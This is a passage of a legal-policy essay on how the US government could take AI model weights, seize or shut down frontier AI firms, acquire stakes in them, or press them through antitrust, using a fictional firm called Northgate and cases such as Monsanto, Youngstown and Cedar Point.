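Britain has a similar power, called Crown use. In the United States, the law is unsettled on whether government use of a patent is a taking under the Constitution. Musser cites a 2006 ruling that a patent owner cannot treat government infringement as a taking. The ruling came from the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims. But the Supreme Court wrote in 1882 that the government could not use a patented invention without just compensation, and it quoted that passage with approval in 2015. Section 1498 currently provides payment either way, so the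 disagreement would matter mainly if Congress reduced that payment.

### Narrower powers over inventions

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets companies and universities keep patents on inventions they make with federal research money. The government gets a free licence for its own use. The agency that funded the research can also "march in" and make the owner license the invention to others, for example if the owner is not putting it to practical use or if public health or safety requires it.

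Agencies refused every march-in petition during the Bayh-Dole Act's first four decades, but in August 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick threatened to use the power against Harvard. An order based on a failure to use the invention cannot take effect until the owner's appeals are over. March-in rights cover only inventions made with federal funding, and frontier firms pay for most of their own research, so few of their patents would qualify. KEI, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, has suggested that Congress could extend march-in rights to some medical inventions developed without government money. A similar law for AI would still cover only patents, not trade secrets or model weights.

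Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. This secrecy order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it. An inventor who obeys the order can claim compensation. Wilfully breaking it carries a penalty of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A firm that never applies for a patent cannot receive a secrecy order, which gives AI companies another reason to rely on trade secrecy.

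Congress went further with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let regulators, after a hearing, declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention was of primary importance to atomic energy. The government could then use the invention and license it to others, and the owner received a reasonable royalty. The scheme covers only patents whose applications were filed before September 1979.

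Congress could copy this approach for AI, requiring a finding, a hearing and a royalty. It would also have to require the AI firm to deliver its model weights, because competitors could not build the model from the firm's patents alone.

### What *Monsanto* protects

The leading case on taking trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to get permission to sell its pesticides. The law let the EPA publish some of the data and use them when considering competitors' applications.

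The Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protected the data to the extent that Missouri law treated them as trade secrets. Whether the EPA had to pay depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted them. The pesticide law had changed twice, so the answer depended on the date:

- **Before 22 October 1972:** The law made no specific promise of secrecy, so there was no taking.
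- **From then until 30 September 1978:** The law promised to protect data that a company had marked as trade secrets. If the EPA broke that promise, it would be a taking unless the competitor's payments covered Monsanto's loss.
- **After that:** The law told companies how the EPA could use and disclose their data, so there was no taking.

A general statute already made it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but the majority did not think this was enough to create a reasonable expectation of secrecy. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on that point because she thought a criminal penalty was at least as strong an assurance as the 1972 promise.

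An AI firm's claim would therefore depend heavily on the terms on which it gave the government access. The voluntary testing framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders do not know its terms. If the government had demanded the information under section 705 of the DPA, it could argue that the firm had notice that the information might be disclosed, because the section has a national-defence exception to confidentiality. The firm could reply that Monsanto chose to submit its data in exchange for a licence, whereas a subpoena is compulsory.

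The Court limited this idea of an exchange in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government had ordered raisin growers to set aside 47% of one year's crop for it, without payment, and argued that the growers could grow something else. The Court held that selling raisins is not a special government benefit, and distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about permission to sell dangerous chemicals.

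Firms do not currently need a federal licence to sell an AI model, so they could rely on *Horne*. If Congress required a licence for dangerous models and made firms deposit their weights to get one, the government would cite *Monsanto*. A model that can break into computers seems closer to the dangerous pesticides in *Monsanto* than to the raisins in *Horne*, which would help the government's case.

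Lower courts have decided few cases of this kind. The property-law blog inversecondemnation describes an August 2025 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California. Drug companies had challenged an Oregon law that could lead to publication of their pricing secrets. They lost, partly because Oregon had never promised to keep the secrets confidential and partly because companies in such a regulated industry should expect disclosure rules. The blog objects that the second reason uses heavy regulation to justify more regulation. AI firms have faced much less regulation than drug companies, so for now that reason is weaker against them.

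xAI has already tried a takings claim against California, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. A federal court refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that such general information would reveal a trade secret. By June xAI had appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A demand for its weights would not leave the same doubt about whether a secret was at stake.

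### Whether a copy counts as a taking

When the government physically takes property, it must pay the owner, no matter how small the loss or how good the reason. If it only regulates the property, courts decide whether it must pay by weighing the economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Owners often lose under that test, so an AI firm would want a court to treat a forced copy as a physical taking.

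If agents carried away Northgate's servers, the seizure would clearly be a taking under *Horne*, which applied the physical-taking rule to movable property as well as land. Copying the weights would be a harder case, because Northgate would still have its own copy and could keep serving its customers.

The firm's best precedent would be *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had given union organizers a right to enter farms, though the growers kept and used their land. The Supreme Court still found a physical taking, six to three, because the growers had lost the right to keep people out. The Court's test, quoted by Hodges and La Fetra (2025) in *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado*, is whether the government has physically taken property "by whatever means" or has only restricted its use. The right to exclude others matters even more for a secret than for a farm, and the Court in *Monsanto*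 called it "central to the very definition of the property interest".

Recent rulings favour the government on this point. In January 2026 the First Circuit rejected a takings claim by the sons of the baseball player Roberto Clemente. Puerto Rico had raised about $15 million from licence plates and vehicle tags bearing his trademark. Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, written in support of the family, explains that the court refused to apply the physical-taking rules to intangible property. In a petition reproduced by inversecondemnation (2026), the family asked the Supreme Court to decide whether intangible property is exempt from those rules. The Court declined the case on 9 November, as Law360 reported in *High Court Passes On Roberto Clemente Plate TM Dispute*, which left the First Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it.

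Weights differ somewhat from a trademark because they exist as files on particular machines, and a firm could cite the Copyright Office's view that they are fixed in a tangible medium. But a judge who followed the First Circuit would probably treat a forced copy as the loss of exclusive information and apply the more flexible test.

The government could also argue that it had taken nothing. Under *Monsanto*, a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. If the NSA ran Northgate's model only for its own analysts, Northgate's competitors would learn nothing from it. O'Connor, too, distinguished use inside an agency from public disclosure. Northgate would answer that the NSA was a potential customer and had taken something it would otherwise have had to buy.

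This defence is more convincing for a short safety test than for years of everyday use. *Cedar Point* also allowed for ordinary health and safety inspections, which could cover a test on the firm's own servers. If the government gave the weights to Northgate's competitors, it could hardly deny that Northgate had lost its secret.

*TakeTok*, an article in a University of Chicago law journal, discusses national security and contraband as possible grounds for not compensating owners. Courts have excused the government from paying for some wartime losses. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for oil terminals in Manila that the Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. The government might similarly owe nothing if it wiped a model to stop an enemy from stealing it, but it would have much more trouble using *Caltex* to justify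 running the model without paying.

### Why the government still needs a statute

The Takings Clause does not give any official the power to take property. Under *Monsanto*, a court cannot enjoin a taking for public use that is "duly authorized by law" if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. If Congress had authorized officials to copy weights, Northgate would probably have to hand them over and seek compensation later. Without such a statute, it could ask a district court to block the demand.

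No current statute clearly lets officials demand a permanent copy of a firm's weights. The Defense Production Act's information power is a weak legal basis for officials to run a model, and its allocation power is untested on this point.

Officials may not always need to demand a copy of a model. Anthropic cannot switch off a model that is running on Pentagon systems, so the Pentagon could in practice keep using it after the licence ended. Anthropic could sue for breach of contract, but it might struggle to get anything except money.

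The public use requirement would not stop Congress from ordering a firm to share its weights with competitors. Monsanto argued that the pesticide law took its data for the private benefit of its competitors, but the Court accepted that avoiding duplicate research and increasing competition were public purposes.

### What the government would pay

Compensation is normally the property's market value at the time of the taking. Frontier firms rarely sell their weights outright, so a court would have to estimate what a copy was worth. Suppose that:

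- Northgate is worth $180 billion.
- Its current model earns $10 billion a year in revenue, of which $4 billion is left after the cost of running it.
- The model will stay competitive for two more years.
- The government would otherwise have bought access for $300 million a year, with the same 40% margin.
- If three competitors had the weights, Northgate would lose three-quarters of its $4 billion margin. A statute makes the competitors pay it $500 million a year between them.

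| What the government does | Northgate's loss | What the government owes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs its own copy and shows it to nobody | $300 million × 40% × 2 years | $240 million |
| Gives the weights to three competitors | $4 billion × 75% × 2 years = $6 billion | $5 billion, after the competitors' $1 billion |
| Takes the whole company | Its market value | $180 billion |

The government would dispute even the first sum, arguing that internal use cost Northgate no competitive advantage. Northgate would say that $240 million was far too low because a second copy would give thieves a second place to steal the weights from. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting weights, points out that a competitor with a stolen copy could serve the model at negligible marginal cost. If a leak would cost Northgate $6 billion and the government's copy added a 5% chance of one, a sensible seller would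 want another $300 million, bringing the price to $540 million.

The second sum depends mostly on how long the model stays competitive. If a better model made it obsolete after six months, Northgate's loss would fall to $1.5 billion, and the government would owe $1.25 billion. Northgate could also argue that its competitors would learn from the weights and build better models. It would have to prove how much money it lost as a result, and the government would call any figure speculative.

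Taking the whole company, by contrast, would require the government to pay for all the future models that investors expect from it. The government might owe compensation even if it called the taking a tax. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a "one-time 50 percent tax" that would give the government half of AI companies' stock. In Reason (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argued that this would be a taking because its purpose is to gain control. If he is right, the government would owe Northgate's shareholders $90 billion.

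The Supreme Court has allowed at least one exception to the market-value rule. *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County* (Somin, 2026) criticises a June ruling that lets local governments pay far less than market value for homes they seize in tax foreclosures. The ruling concerns the collection of unpaid taxes, so it would not help the government much against a firm that owed no taxes.

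A compensation case has no fixed timetable, and a hard one can last more than a decade. Section 1498 has a separate rule on legal costs for patent suits that have been pending for more than ten years. Zoltek, a carbon-fibre company, sued in 1996 over material used in stealth aircraft. It lost the 2006 ruling on patents and takings and was still in court in 2016. The Horne family refused to hand over their raisins in 2002 and won in 2015, although they were fighting a fine and did not have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

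Northgate would normally receive interest on a takings award. At 4% a year, $5 billion would grow to about $7.4 billion over ten years. But Northgate would have to stay in business until then without the money, and its model would have been obsolete for eight of those years. The agency that took the weights might bear little of the cost, because a permanent federal fund usually pays court judgments.

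The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim while the plaintiff has a suit pending elsewhere over the same facts. If Northgate first went to a district court to stop the taking, it would normally have to finish that case before seeking compensation, and it would have to file the compensation claim within six years of the taking.

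## Taking over a firm or shutting it down: emergency powers and seizure

A copy of a firm's weights gives the government only the model the firm has already built. To get the next one, or to stop the firm from building it, officials would need control of the firm's data centres, staff and computing contracts. No president has seized an AI company. The main precedent is from the Korean War, when President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills for less than two months.

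### The steel seizure

In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers could not agree on a new contract. Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, but the board's report did not settle it, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, directing Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills and keep them running.

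Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer made each company's president the operating manager for the United States, and the companies could still pay dividends. But Sawyer could now set wages, the issue in dispute. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

- Day 0 (8 April): Truman signs the order.
- Day 1 (9 April): He reports the seizure to Congress, which takes no action.
- Day 22 (30 April): A district judge grants a preliminary injunction. An appeals court suspends it the same day.
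- Day 25 (3 May): The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case.
- Day 34 (12 May): The Court begins hearing argument.
- Day 55 (2 June): The Court rules against Truman, six to three.

The companies won their first ruling in about three weeks but waited almost five more weeks to get the mills back. After the Supreme Court ruled, the workers went on strike for 53 days.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the government argued that the steel companies did not need an injunction because they could seek compensation later. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this, reasoning that it was doubtful whether the Court of Claims would pay for a seizure that no law allowed, and that the harm from the government running a business would be hard to measure. An AI firm could make both arguments if the government seized it.

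Black found no authority for Truman's order. Two statutes let the President seize property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It called one of them, the requisition title of the DPA, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize businesses in labour disputes. Black wrote that Truman's command of the armed forces did not authorise the order either, because keeping production going was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

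### Jackson's three categories

Black's reasoning leaves a president almost no room to act without a statute. But according to an encyclopedia entry on the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only he and William O. Douglas in the majority insisted on specific authority for a seizure. Courts today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. Jackson, who had defended the seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941 as President Roosevelt's attorney general, acknowledged that undefined presidential powers have "practical advantages" as well as "grave dangers". He sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them.

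A president's legal authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the action. Seizing an AI firm's plant would meet that condition if the Pentagon had placed a valid order under one of the surviving seizure statutes, the firm had refused it, and the President acted within the statute's terms. The firm could still dispute whether the statute covered AI.

If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the legality of the action may depend on the circumstances. If foreign hackers were copying a frontier model's weights and the firm could not stop them, a court might allow soldiers to control the data centre for two days as an emergency measure. It would be much less likely to allow an occupation that lasted for months after the attack ended.

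A president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and Jackson put the steel seizure in this category. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* quotes his warning that courts must cautiously examine a power "so conclusive and preclusive". If Trump had taken over Anthropic in February 2026 because it refused the Pentagon's contract terms, the case would probably have fallen into the same category, because he would have been ignoring the conditions Congress has set for seizing a plant.

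The government would argue that such a case belongs in the middle category because Congress let the DPA's requisition power expire but never forbade seizures. It could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the President suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran without a specific statute, partly because Congress had long tolerated presidents settling similar claims. But Congress has no comparable record of tolerating presidential takeovers of businesses since 1952.

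### Seizure powers that lapsed and those that survive

The DPA originally had seven titles. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, explains that Congress renewed only three of them in 1953. The requisition power lapsed along with the titles on wages and prices, labour disputes and credit. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which Roosevelt used to take over plants during strikes, expired after the Second World War. Three older powers are still in force:

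| | Trigger | What the President can do | Fit with an AI firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A firm refuses or fails to fill an order for articles or materials for the armed forces | Take and operate the firm's "plant, mine, or other facility" | A data centre may be a facility, but access to a model is a service |
| Title 10, section 4882 | War, or imminent war, and a firm's refusal of an order | Take and operate a plant that can make arms or "necessary supplies" | Poor, because the section concerns manufacturing |
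| Communications Act, section 706 | A presidential proclamation of war or a threat of war. For radio, another national emergency is enough | Close or take control of communications facilities | Covers a data centre's connections better than the model |

The other statute Truman could have used in 1952 was the Selective Service section, which does not require a war or a declared emergency. Under the current text, the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, the President must determine that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security, and Congress must have authorised the purchase exclusively for the armed forces. The section also covers atomic energy. If the firm refuses the order, the President can take "immediate possession" of its plant and pay rent. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

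If the order is worth more than $25 million, the government must notify the armed services committees and then wait for 60 days of continuous congressional session. That can take much longer than 60 calendar days because long recesses do not count. The law also lets either chamber veto the order, but the Supreme Court held one-chamber vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so probably only the delay still matters. An official could avoid the wait by keeping the order to $25 million or less. If Northgate charged the Pentagon $300 million a year, $25 million would buy one month.

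The section's wording also makes it harder to use against an AI firm. A court might treat a file of model weights as an "article", but the Pentagon would have to order the weights themselves rather than a subscription to the model. The President can seize only a facility "of such person", meaning the firm that refused the order. Many of the chips that Anthropic uses are in data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, which would not have refused an order.

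The *Industrial mobilization* provision in Title 10 of the U.S. Code applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". It does not define "imminent" or require Congress to declare war. In 2026, with American forces fighting abroad, the government would have had a serious argument that this condition was met, but it would also have had to persuade a court that a data centre manufactures supplies.

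Judges have read such words broadly before. In December 1944 Roosevelt ordered the Army to seize stores and warehouses belonging to Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer that had defied the government's labour board. The War Labor Disputes Act let the government seize facilities for the manufacture or production of useful goods. A district judge ruled that selling goods was not production, but the Seventh Circuit reversed him in 1945. The Army returned the property before the Supreme Court could rule. Commerce's lawyers could cite the Seventh Circuit's ruling today, although judges now read statutes more strictly and no longer expect to defer to a wartime government on almost everything.

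Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to letting the President shut down a frontier AI firm. Once he has proclaimed a threat of war, he can close "any facility or station for wire communication", even if the firm has not refused an order. The Act defines wire communication broadly enough to include equipment and services incidental to sending messages, so a data centre's internet links would probably qualify. Closing them would cut customers off from the model, but the firm could keep training new ones inside the building. The government could argue that the computers are also part of the communications facility, but that reading would let a president close almost any office with a network.

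No current statute expressly lets the President order a dangerous model shut down, though bills in Congress would create such a power.

### IEEPA and the problem of a domestic firm

The President can act much faster under IEEPA than under the seizure statutes. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, but he can issue the first order the same day. Congress can end the emergency early only by passing a resolution, which he can veto. While the emergency lasts, he can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

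The required foreign interest is easy to find in a frontier firm, but it may not cover all of the firm's property. If a Gulf fund owned 8% of Northgate, the President could freeze the fund's shares. He could also stop Northgate from selling to customers in a particular country. To freeze the whole company, he would have to argue that foreigners had an interest in all its property.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that it suspected of supporting terrorism. The Seventh Circuit held in 2002 that American incorporation did not protect the charity if foreigners would benefit from its property. But the charity raised money to spend abroad, while a frontier firm earns money mainly for shareholders who are mostly American. A court would probably find an 8% foreign stake too small to justify freezing the other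 92%.

IEEPA also would not give the government the firm's technology. An asset freeze can stop a firm from paying its staff or its cloud bills, but it does not entitle officials to run the firm's models. Under IEEPA, the President can take title to property only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreigners involved. The Supreme Court has held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, so judges are unlikely to find that it authorizes taking over American companies.

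Congress exempted "informational materials" from IEEPA to protect the exchange of books, films and news. In 2020 two federal judges blocked parts of Trump's ban on the video app TikTok, partly because its users exchanged such materials. According to an essay in Harvard Law Review, Fable and its answers are arguably informational materials too. The argument is strong for essays a chatbot writes and weaker for the weights, which the government could describe as a machine. In the government's favor, the essay notes that Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services.

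Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019 under IEEPA, lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information and communications technology supplied by companies owned or controlled by a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. In 2024 Commerce used the resulting rules to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

The order does not suit a dispute with an American AI firm. The Harvard essay points out that Trump wrote it to control imports, while the June letter to Anthropic restricted exports. Commerce could make Northgate remove Chinese servers or stop building on a Chinese company's model. Northgate could replace the components and carry on, though that might be expensive.

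### What a seized lab would be worth

Even if a statute allowed the President to seize an AI firm, he would get its buildings and machines but could not make its researchers stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bars forced labour, and competitors would be eager to hire the researchers. In 1952 the steelworkers had reason to keep working under Commerce Secretary Sawyer, because he might raise their pay. An AI firm's staff, by contrast, might agree with the firm's objection that led to the seizure.

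The seizures of Montgomery Ward show how much trouble an uncooperative company can cause. During one in April 1944, soldiers had to carry the chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office. When the Army took over some of the company's property that December, managers were again unwilling to help, and the seized stores depended on parts of the business that the Army did not control. The Army still kept the stores open for about ten months, since clerks could sell the stock already in the warehouses and the government could find other managers.

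A frontier lab's equivalent of that stock is its finished model. A small team could probably keep the model running if enough engineers who understood the servers stayed. Training a better one would be far harder without the researchers. If Northgate's model stayed competitive for two years, the government would have that long to rebuild the staff before the model it had seized fell behind.

Computing power would be easier to secure. A lab that stopped paying its cloud bills would lose access to its chips, and some contracts let either side end them at short notice. But the government could pay the bills itself and use rated orders under the DPA to make the cloud companies keep supplying the lab. A shutdown would not require this cooperation, but officials would still have to stop departing researchers from taking copies of the weights.

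### Partial ownership by agreement

The government can also gain influence over a company by becoming a shareholder. Tom's Hardware reported that in August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares at $20.47 each. The grants came under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it has much less formal power over Intel than its golden share gives it over US Steel.

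The federal government's stake in Intel rose in value from $8.9 billion to $42 billion, according to Fortune (2026), but under federal budget rules no budget document recorded this paper gain. Intel's shares then fell almost 40% between June and August.

The legal basis for the government's stake in Intel is disputed. Lincicome (2026) objects in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that the CHIPS Act does not expressly authorise the government to hold shares. Intel shareholders have sued the company's board and the government, claiming that officials had no right to demand equity for grants the Biden administration had already made. Taylor-Kale (2026), who ran industrial policy at the Pentagon under Biden, welcomed the suit in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*. She thinks the shareholders are doing what Congress has failed to do.

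Intel was the start of a much larger programme. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* counts $26.5 billion in 29 ownership deals since January 2025, seven of them involving the Pentagon. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, found that the Pentagon had never stated a legal basis for its stakes and that the likely ones do not justify them. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reported that a Senate committee wants to add an oversight board and briefings for Congress. Lincicome notes that the same defence bill would expressly authorise the Pentagon to own stakes, which he takes as a sign that it lacked clear authority before. Congress sometimes confirms a power that an agency already has, so the provision suggests this but does not prove it.

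#### OpenAI's offer

Intel was waiting for federal money that the government could turn into shares. Frontier AI firms have no comparable grants to convert, but they want official goodwill when they release a model. On 2 July 2026, six days after OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request, news outlets reported that the company had proposed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) describes a plan to donate the shares to a public wealth fund, which other AI companies would also join. OpenAI had first raised the idea in early 2025, so it did not come up with the offer to get GPT-5.6 released.

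Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that a deal to give the government shares in OpenAI would probably need an act of Congress. The two sides would also have to decide whether the shares carry voting rights, since OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company. They have not announced an agreement.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in a company it is supposed to oversee, though it would not let officials dictate a release or a military contract. Officials might approve a risky model because a delay would lower the share price, or favour OpenAI over a competitor. Lincicome cites reports that Trump and Lutnick pressed Apple's chief executive to use Intel's factories while the executive was asking them for a tariff exemption.

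Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% stock tax on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, aiming to give a public fund enough shares to control their decisions (Roll Call, 2026). A seven-member commission would hold the shares and vote them to block decisions that hurt the public (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The President would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The bill had no official cosponsors when Sanders published it in June (Fortune, 2026).

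Some people expect or want the government to go further. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has predicted full nationalisation of frontier AI firms. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not control a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution brings similar demands for central control.

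A company that accepts the government as a shareholder cannot choose which administration will later use the shares. In October, Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives looking ahead to the 2028 election were already considering how to use such stakes for their own goals.

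## Using antitrust cases, merger review and state attorneys general

A government can influence a frontier firm's business decisions without owning shares in it. Under antitrust law, federal officials can delay a firm's mergers or sue it for monopolisation. State attorneys general have their own powers, and in 2025 two of them used charity law to change how OpenAI restructured itself.

### What the antitrust agencies can do

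The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share federal antitrust enforcement. The head of the division can approve a lawsuit, while the FTC's commissioners vote on whether to bring one.

| Tool | What officials must show | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolisation suit | At trial, that the firm has monopoly power and gained or kept it by unfairly excluding competitors | About five years in the Google and Meta cases |
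| Merger review | Nothing to delay a deal. To block one, that it may substantially lessen competition | 30 days at first, and often about a year if officials want more information |
| FTC information order | No suspected violation | AI firms had 45 days to answer in 2024 |

Companies must notify both agencies of most deals worth more than $133.9 million, then wait 30 days before closing. During that time either agency can send a "second request", a demand for documents and data that can require the companies to produce millions of pages. They then cannot close until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. They have no practical way to challenge a second request in court. An agency has to sue to block the deal permanently.

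### Why delay can matter more than the verdict

Suppose Northgate, the fictional AI firm, agrees to buy a data-centre company for $6 billion. Either side can cancel the deal after a year, and Northgate must pay the seller $300 million if regulators have prevented the purchase by then.

- Day 20: Northgate notifies the agencies.
- Day 50: The Justice Department sends a second request.
- Day 200: Both companies finish answering it.
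- Day 290: The department sues. The 30-day wait ended on Day 230, but Northgate had promised officials another 60 days, as companies often do.
- Day 365: The seller can walk away.
- Day 440: The judge rules for Northgate.

Northgate wins the case, but by then it may have lost the data centre and $300 million. Even if the department had cleared the deal on Day 290, Northgate would have got the computing power eight months later than it hoped. An official who wanted something else from Northgate could therefore get a lot in return for a quick decision.

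Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British chip designer, in September 2020. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, and the companies abandoned it two months later, about six months before the trial was due to begin. British and EU regulators were also investigating the deal, so the FTC's suit was not the only obstacle.

A firm with no deal pending is much less exposed. Frontier firms grow mainly by hiring people and building or renting data centres, which normally needs no antitrust clearance. They can also avoid buying a company outright. In 2024 Microsoft instead hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models.

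### The cases against Google and Meta

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over its dominance in internet search. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally kept a monopoly. The court entered final judgment on 5 December 2025, more than five years after the suit began. Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* describes the judgment as a six-year framework to promote competition in search.

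Generative AI barely existed as a business when the case began, but it shaped the remedy. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system, partly because AI chatbots had already begun to compete with it. Tech Policy Press' *Google Dodges Breakup in Landmark Antitrust Ruling Over Its Search Engine* quotes his complaint that he had to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was "not exactly a judge's forte". He barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for search and its Gemini chatbot app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

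An antitrust case can also put pressure on a frontier firm that is not a defendant. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google, an investor in Anthropic, sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt it, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025.

The FTC lost its case against Meta on 18 November 2025. It had sued in December 2020 over the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Judge James Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove Meta has a monopoly now, regardless of its power when it bought the apps. By the time of the trial, TikTok and YouTube were competing with Meta. The FTC said in January 2026 that it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026).

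Meta's defence would be even stronger for a frontier firm, because the leading model can change several times in a year. By the time a monopolisation suit reached trial, the market at issue would probably have disappeared. The firm could still face large legal fees, and its executives could lose a great deal of time to the suit.

### Ordering AI firms to explain their partnerships

The FTC can study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about the cloud companies' investments in the two AI developers. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

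The staff found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Some investors also got a share of revenue, rights to be consulted on major decisions, and confidential technical information. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for a developer to change cloud companies and for other start-ups to find computing power. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became FTC chair three days later, supported publishing the facts but objected to the section on possible harm to competition.

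In September 2025 the FTC sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions to children. In early 2026 it was still investigating Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses. The FTC can use what it learns from these inquiries in a later lawsuit.

### Evidence of political interference

The clearest evidence that a president used antitrust for political ends comes from Richard Nixon's tapes. In April 1971 Nixon called Richard Kleindienst, the deputy attorney general, and ordered him to drop an appeal in a merger case against the conglomerate ITT. Nixon relented after the attorney general warned him of the consequences, and the Justice Department settled the case that summer. An ITT subsidiary had meanwhile pledged money for the Republican convention. Nixon denied any connection, saying he objected to the department's hostility to big companies.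 Kleindienst, who had told the Senate that the White House did not interfere, later pleaded guilty to failing to testify fully.

On another tape from that year, Nixon and his aide Charles Colson discussed antitrust suits against the television networks, whose position was closer to that of an AI firm that has angered a president. Nixon reasoned that threatening to sue might improve their coverage more than suing would. The Justice Department sued the networks in 1972.

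The evidence is less conclusive for AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, which owned CNN. Trump promised to block the deal during the 2016 campaign and often attacked CNN. The Justice Department sued in November 2017. *The New Yorker* later reported that Trump had told an aide to make sure the department sued, and that the aide did not pass on the instruction. Makan Delrahim, who ran the Antitrust Division, swore that the White House had not directed the case. AT&T won the case in June 2018, almost 20 months after announcing the deal.

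In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. It settled in June, days before trial, and let the purchase go ahead on the condition that Hewlett Packard Enterprise sell a small business and license some of Juniper's software. In July the department fired two senior antitrust officials. One of them, Roger Alford, publicly accused colleagues of giving in to well-connected lobbyists. The department insisted that it had settled on the merits. It also cited national security, arguing that a stronger American company could compete better with China's Huawei. Alford had inside knowledge, but his firing also gave him a grievance, and the department's critics have not produced evidence comparable to the Nixon tapes.

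In June 2025 the FTC approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on the public condition that they not steer clients' advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. The FTC said the condition would prevent collusion between agencies. It also served a political goal of the administration, because conservatives had long complained of advertising boycotts.

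#### Why companies rarely prove selective enforcement

Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who alleges selective prosecution must show that the government spared others in a similar position and acted from an improper motive. Courts have applied similar rules to civil cases. The defendant needs some evidence of both before it can get the government's internal files, where proof of the motive would usually be.

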